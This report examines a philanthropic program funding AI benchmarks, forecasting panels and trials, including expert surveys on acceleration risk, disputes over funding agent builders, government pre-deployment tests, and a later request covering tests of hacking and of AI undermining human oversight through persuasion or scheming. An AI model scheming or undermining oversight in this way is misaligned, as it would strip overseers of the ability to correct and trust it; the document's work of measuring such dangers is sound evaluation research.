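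*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from its first survey for the first time. The main advantage of a fixed panel is that the same people can answer a question again. Averages from separate one-off surveys may differ because different people answered, whereas a panel can show which individuals changed their minds and, eventually, whether they were more accurate than those who didn't.

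### Forecasts and outcomes

In August and September 2025, the LEAP panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Mathematicians had solved only one of these seven famous problems. The median expert estimate was 60%. A quarter of experts gave more than 81%, and a quarter gave less than 30%.

If the answer is yes, forecasts of 30%, 60% and 81% have Brier scores of 0.49, 0.16 and about 0.04, respectively. If the answer is no, their scores are 0.09, 0.36 and about 0.66.

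The answer to a single question is weak evidence about the panel's accuracy, because an event with a 60% chance of happening fails to happen 40% of the time. Judging forecasters requires many questions with known answers.

Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute scored a larger set of 38 resolved questions from its older tournament and found that forecasters had underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that subject experts had given a 21.4% chance to the result that AI achieved on MATH and 25% to the result on MMLU. Superforecasters, despite their strong record on other subjects, had given 9.3% and 7.2%.

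Forecasters sometimes overestimate progress too, so raising every forecast would be a poor way to correct for their underestimates. Many expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of coding tasks, to rise from 72% when they answered to about 90% by the end of 2025. The actual result was closer to 80%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

These AI results are test scores, which are easy to check. The forecasts that matter most for policy concern jobs, crime and catastrophes, and many will take years to resolve. LEAP includes short-term questions partly to learn whether people who answer them well hold different views about the long term. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that this combination of predictions, explanations and later checks might be the most flexible tool available. It can cover things that no benchmark measures, such as whether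 companies will report that they are hiring less because of AI. Open Philanthropy was evidently satisfied with the institute's work, since it recommended giving the institute another $10,080,000 over three years, according to Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support*.

### Trials of people using AI

Randomized controlled trials were first on the request's list of ideas, but the only known grant for them is $54,650 for Merali's project. The best illustration of their value is a 2025 trial by METR, which received none of the known grants. Software developers in that trial completed items on their own to-do lists more slowly with AI than without it.

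A benchmark of coding agents could not have shown this, because it measures whether an agent can finish a task. A trial also captures the time people spend giving instructions, checking the output and fixing mistakes. The result differs sharply from that of the 2022 Copilot trial, in which AI roughly halved the time programmers needed. That trial used one standard exercise, while METR used the developers' real work, which may explain part of the difference. The participants and tools also differed, so comparing the two trials cannot isolate the cause.

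Trial results go out of date quickly. Cotra welcomed METR's study but did not expect the slowdown to last, and a result from 2025 is poor evidence about the much stronger agents of late 2026. Merali's project addressed this by testing how much a model's scale affects people's performance on economically relevant tasks. If performance rises steadily with scale, researchers can roughly predict the next model's effect on performance before anyone runs a trial. The prediction fails if the next model changes how people work, for example by doing the whole task alone.

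A trial of individual workers also cannot show what happens to a company or an industry. Cotra would like AI companies to give new tools to some teams earlier than others and compare the teams' productivity. She also suggested measuring output at factories that have adopted AI heavily, such as a solar panel plant. Many of these measurements depend on companies that may prefer to keep the results private, which is another reason a public request for proposals could obtain only part of the evidence.

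### A later request on global health

In 2026 Coefficient Giving again invited proposals on AI's effects, with a budget of $10 million to $30 million and a deadline of 21 August. The new request, *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*, differs from the earlier one in focusing on health and prosperity, particularly in poorer countries. Another fund covers catastrophic risks.

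Some of its suggestions resemble those of 2023. One is a quarterly survey of income, hours and employment in jobs that AI may threaten, such as outsourced office work and content moderation. But Coefficient Giving now wants applicants to explain who will use their findings and what decision they will inform, and says it is very unlikely to fund research without a clear path to impact.

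## How experts, critics and the funder judged the program

In the late summer of 2023, before launching the requests for proposals, Cotra surveyed 47 fairly senior people about the risk of accelerating AI. All of them had worked full-time for several years on reducing the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster from AI. She told them in her email that she expected the work to bring superhuman AI sooner. She thought the benefits were larger, because good measurements could convince people that such AI was close, if it was, and would let companies and governments tie precautions to what AI systems could do.

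### The survey on acceleration risk

Cotra mainly wanted to check whether she was about to fall victim to the "unilateralist's curse", which can arise when several people could each take a step that affects everyone and each decides alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of twenty countries that could each cool the planet by spraying particles into the air. Nineteen decide that this would do more harm than good, but the twentieth disagrees and goes ahead, so the country with the most optimistic estimate decides for everyone.

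Their model has N agents who all want the best for the world. The step has a true value V, and each agent's estimate of it is V plus a random error. An agent takes the step if its estimate is above zero. When V is negative, a single agent acts by mistake with probability p = 1 − F(−V), where F(x) is the probability that the error is no greater than x. The probability that at least one of the N agents acts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, one agent makes the mistake 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent makes it is about 50% with four agents and 82% with ten, even though nobody is selfish and the estimates are as likely to be too low as too high.

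One remedy is for agents to compare their views before anyone acts. Cotra's version was to ask whether most informed people would want to stop her. Thirty of the 47 replied:

| Overall view of the request | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Lean positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

First reactions were more mixed. Sixteen people instinctively liked the idea, while 11 felt torn or found it complicated.

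Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had been opposed, a majority of 25 out of 47 would still have been in favor. The sample is a bigger problem. Cotra chose it herself, though she tried to cover academics, company staff, policy specialists and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group with an especially pessimistic view of AI. The 17 respondents who let her publish their names included Christiano, her husband; Luke Muehlhauser and Claire Zabel, who led other teams at Open Philanthropy; and Bostrom.

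One reader objected online that an independent party should have run the survey. Cotra had a lot of influence over funding in the field, the replies were not anonymous, and her invitation began "I want to launch". The criticism is fair, because people who may need a funder's money have a reason to be polite about its plans. The survey is decent evidence that the request was not one person's eccentric idea, but weak evidence of how strongly people in the field supported it.

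Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered "no idea". He thought there was a good chance that evaluations would fail to measure the real dangers and give a false sense of security. Even if they succeeded, he didn't think anyone had a workable plan for what to do next. He would rather have seen effort go into hard limits on AI abilities. He could imagine evaluations helping to enforce such limits, but didn't expect people to use them that way.

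Soares's first worry has some support. Agents solved all of Cybench soon after the best one scored low in August 2024, so that low score would have been poor grounds for reassurance. His second worry, that developers would not act on bad news, is harder to judge. By early 2025 Open Philanthropy could point to "if-then commitments", in which developers promise a specific response, such as pausing training, if a model reaches a certain level of ability. Sixteen companies had signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Such commitments give test results a use they lacked when Soares wrote, but a better benchmark cannot make developers act on bad results.

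Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, leaned positive but thought it would be bad if the money paid for something like a $5 million effort to train advanced models on many game environments. He thought smaller projects that adapted existing models for under about $1 million were probably good on balance. None of the known grants was for training such a large model. Several were well above $1 million, but they paid for benchmarks.

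Even supporters had reservations. Daniel Kokotajlo was positive but thought there was about a 50% chance that Cotra had something better to do with her time. Jonathan Uesato was more confident about tests of dangerous abilities than about tests of real-world ability in general, because results from the dangerous-ability tests are less ambiguous and less useful for building better products. The grants later leaned toward his preference, with far more money going to tests of hacking than to tests of office work.

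### The dispute over agent builders

In July 2024, the month the benchmark request closed, a post on an online forum for effective altruists raised the objection again, pointing out that at least two grants had gone to professors who were developing agents. Karthik Narasimhan at Princeton described his goal as building intelligent agents that learn from experience. Graham Neubig at Carnegie Mellon had co-founded All Hands AI, a company whose main project was OpenDevin, an open-source agent that writes software. A commenter said the Carnegie Mellon grant seemed to fund OpenDevin directly and asked for more transparency.

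The grant's stated purpose was to fund a benchmark of office tasks, not OpenDevin. But the two are hard to separate completely, because every project had to test at least one agent, and a team that builds agents will learn from seeing where they fail.

Open Philanthropy had addressed this problem in its webinar eight months earlier. Max Nadeau, who helped Cotra write the request, said that grantees would have to put some effort into a capable agent, because a poor one would understate what existing models can do. He expected most of the effort to go into measurement. The webinar slides, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, listed projects to build more capable agents as out of scope. According to the slides, grantees could sometimes reduce the risk by not releasing a benchmark, and the presenter's personal view was that, for most benchmarks, better governance and more agreement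 about what AI can do outweighed the acceleration.

Keeping a benchmark private prevents developers from training toward its tasks, but it also prevents outside skeptics, whom the request was meant to persuade, from inspecting them. Cybench and LAB-Bench, the best-known benchmarks the program funded, were mostly public.

Owen Cotton-Barratt gave the most detailed reply to the complaint. He saw nothing wrong in principle with paying people to do useful work when they also do harmful work, and thought benchmarks suited this because a funder can easily see whether the grantee delivered. He also thought "advancing capabilities" was too crude a category, because it includes some of the best and some of the worst things people could do. On acceleration, he expected that without these benchmarks developers would find comparable targets elsewhere, but people would understand AI progress less well.

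That last argument holds only if the funded benchmarks differ from those industry would have produced. It is stronger for hacking or biology than for software engineering, where companies that sell coding agents already want good tests. So the two grants in the complaint were among the harder ones to defend this way.

Cotton-Barratt was still mildly skeptical of the grants because he suspected that most projects of this type end up underwhelming. The person who had started the discussion noted that the research group Epoch AI was offering about $100,000 for six months' work leading a mathematics benchmark. That is a loose comparison, since a leader's pay does not cover a team, human testers or the cost of running models. Cotton-Barratt thought the size of the grants was normal for academia but at first sight somewhat high. Another commenter judged the grants by how many academics they would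 draw into AI safety, and thought that about $1.5 million was probably too much for one new researcher but almost certainly worthwhile for ten.

### Cotra's forecast of saturation

The benchmark tasks Cotra funded would take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours. She roughly forecast that agents would saturate them between early and late 2026, two to three years after the grants. She expected agents to be about halfway there by the end of 2024, reliable at moderately difficult half-hour tasks but struggling with tasks of more than an hour. She based this on the MATH benchmark, where models took about a year and a half to get halfway and perhaps another year to reach saturation.

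Around the start of 2025 she wrote that progress was about twice as fast as this. Agents could already do self-contained programming tasks that take experts several hours. She thought Cybench, SWE-bench Verified, METR's RE-Bench and various biology benchmarks were on track to saturate by early 2025.

For the benchmarks with known scores, her original forecast turned out to be closer:

- Agents saturated Cybench by spring 2026, at the early end of her first range. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy still listed Cybench as an example of a challenging benchmark.
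- On SWE-bench Verified, the best score was only about 80% at the end of 2025.
- On LAB-Bench, models had caught up with people in some categories by early 2025. But in 2026 questions that required database searches were still difficult.

She was right that these benchmarks would not last as long as MATH. Models saturated Cybench within about 20 months of its release in August 2024, compared with roughly 30 months for MATH by her estimate. But she wrongly expected the second half of the gains to come as quickly as the first. One likely reason progress slowed is that Cybench's tasks range from minutes to more than a day of work for the fastest human team, so the last tasks to be solved are far harder than the first.

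Cotra shortened her forecasts for advanced AI considerably, mainly because agents' scores on tasks of a few hours had improved so quickly. She did not shorten them as much as the scores alone would have suggested, because people were getting much less use out of agents outside programming than she had predicted. For example, she had expected a product that could book flights and shop for simple goods well enough for her to use it, and none had appeared. Cotra already took the danger seriously, so her change of mind is little evidence of whether the benchmarks could persuade a skeptic.

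### Government tests and the 2025 request

The clearest sign that others valued the benchmarks came from the US and UK governments' AI Safety Institutes (US AISI and UK AISI). Open Philanthropy reports that the institutes used LAB-Bench and Cybench in their joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI's o1, released that December. The institutes describe these tests in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Open Philanthropy also reports that evaluators had used other tasks from the program privately.

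Government testers took up both benchmarks quickly, within a few months of their release that summer. The benchmarks were only part of the testing. In the technical report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) list LAB-Bench under the American institute's biology tests, while the British institute's hacking tests covered four areas, from finding vulnerabilities to planning and carrying out an attack. It is unclear how much the results mattered, because both companies released their models and neither institute's use of the benchmarks shows that a worrying score would have prevented a release.

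In February 2025 Open Philanthropy opened a successor request, with grants of $200,000 to $5 million, according to its *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*. The funder thought evaluations were not mature enough for the role that governments and companies were giving them. In its view, existing benchmarks were too easy and covered too few dangers, researchers could not predict how models' abilities would grow, and outside evaluators had too little access to the models.

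The new request was also narrower in its aims. In 2023 applicants could propose tests of whether agents might replace accountants or programmers. In 2025 they had to link each benchmark to a plausible way that AI could cause a global catastrophe, and Open Philanthropy named four groups of abilities:

- AI research and development;
- mastering unfamiliar, hostile environments;
- undermining human oversight, for instance through persuasion or scheming;
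- hacking, ideally from the first step of an attack to the last.

Open Philanthropy wanted tests that could "rule in" a danger, meaning that a high score would be convincing evidence that a model is dangerous. Such a test has to include the hardest steps an attacker would face. A high score on an easier test doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, though a low score can suggest that it is not yet dangerous.

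Of the three Cs, Open Philanthropy still required construct validity and had become stricter about consequential tasks, but a continuous scale was now only a bonus. It had also become stricter about scientific method. In 2023 it had been willing to give up exact reproducibility, but it now required grantees to document their setup fully and to keep some test questions private to check whether models had seen the public ones.

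One of the new grants is larger than any known grant from the 2023 request. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Cyberoffense Benchmark* records $3,390,000 over three years for a team led by Dawn Song to test every stage of a cyberattack.

### Cotra's retrospective

Cotra told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that she was "pretty happy" with how the grants had turned out. She also said a skeptic could argue that, with much less effort per grant, she might have funded twice as much work across ten areas by taking the easiest opportunities in each.

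She defended this by saying that studying a field closely changes the details of a funder's decisions, and that it had let her work with researchers on the version of their idea that best served her goals. But she accepted that a funder is often still uncertain afterward and has to spread its money across several options. Nobody can settle this argument from the results, because there is no way to compare them with those of projects that Open Philanthropy might have funded in the other nine areas.

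The work was also hard on her. Holden Karnofsky, her manager and main partner in debate, left around the time she took over the portfolio. She wrote a long memo proposing that the organization base its safety grants on a deeper understanding of the research. She had hoped its leaders would argue with her about it, but they had little time and little background in AI. They had some doubts but let her go ahead, and she felt lonely.

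Several people worked part-time on the benchmark request, but Cotra thinks she might have got through the grants faster alone. She blamed her perfectionism as a manager and a vision that was still too vague for new staff to follow. In September 2024, soon after the request closed, she began a four-month break. The request had attracted many applications, so a lack of staff time probably limited the program more than a lack of ideas.

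Her harshest criticism was of benchmarks themselves, which she told 80,000 Hours consistently overestimate real-world performance because their tasks are clean and contained. She did not think high scores alone would lead anyone to warn of a sudden acceleration in AI research. Even a perfect score on every benchmark then available would not have convinced her that an AI system could take over the world. She expected each generation of tests to saturate and be replaced by a harder one. She considered measured productivity inside AI companies a much clearer signal, though a later one.

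This is a significant retreat from 2023, when Open Philanthropy hoped for benchmarks that would warn everyone in advance. Cotra also named Arvind Narayanan as a prominent skeptic whose change of mind would carry weight with the public. The program had given him a grant to build tests, but evidently had not changed his mind by 2025.

No outside body appears to have evaluated the program as a whole. Apart from the forum discussions, the published judgments come from Open Philanthropy and its staff.

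### What the money changed

The dates suggest that several projects were under way before the money arrived. Good Ventures dates Stanford's grant to July 2024, and the team released Cybench in August. Writing and solving 40 hacking tasks and testing eight models on them takes more than a month, so the researchers must have started earlier, either with other money or because they expected the grant. An award date can come well after a funder's decision, so the early start doesn't prove that Cybench would have existed without the grant.

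FutureHouse probably also began work on LAB-Bench before its grant. The grant dates from March 2024 and the first 2,457 questions came out in July, and four months is a short time to write that many questions and find people to answer them. The grant may have mattered more for later work, since it covered two years. The Algorithmic Research Group already had Open Philanthropy's support in September 2023, as Good Ventures notes, so the public request cannot have started the group's project, though an earlier grant may have.

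TheAgentCompany is the best candidate for a project that the money made possible. Longterm Wiki, a website that reproduces grant records, dates the Carnegie Mellon grant to March 2024. The benchmark came out later that year, which left enough time to build most of it with the grant. It also closely follows the request for proposals. But Neubig's team was already working on agents and would have needed some way to test them even without the grant.

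Cotra's own account also suggests that the program had only a modest effect on whether agent benchmarks were built. Many academics were already keen to work on agents, so some would have built benchmarks without her. METR produced RE-Bench with no known grant from the program. The request probably had more influence on what researchers built. Cotra used the application form to push teams toward harder and more realistic tasks, and warned them that tasks they considered hard enough probably weren't. An academic team working alone would have had good reasons to choose short tasks that are cheap to run and easy to grade.
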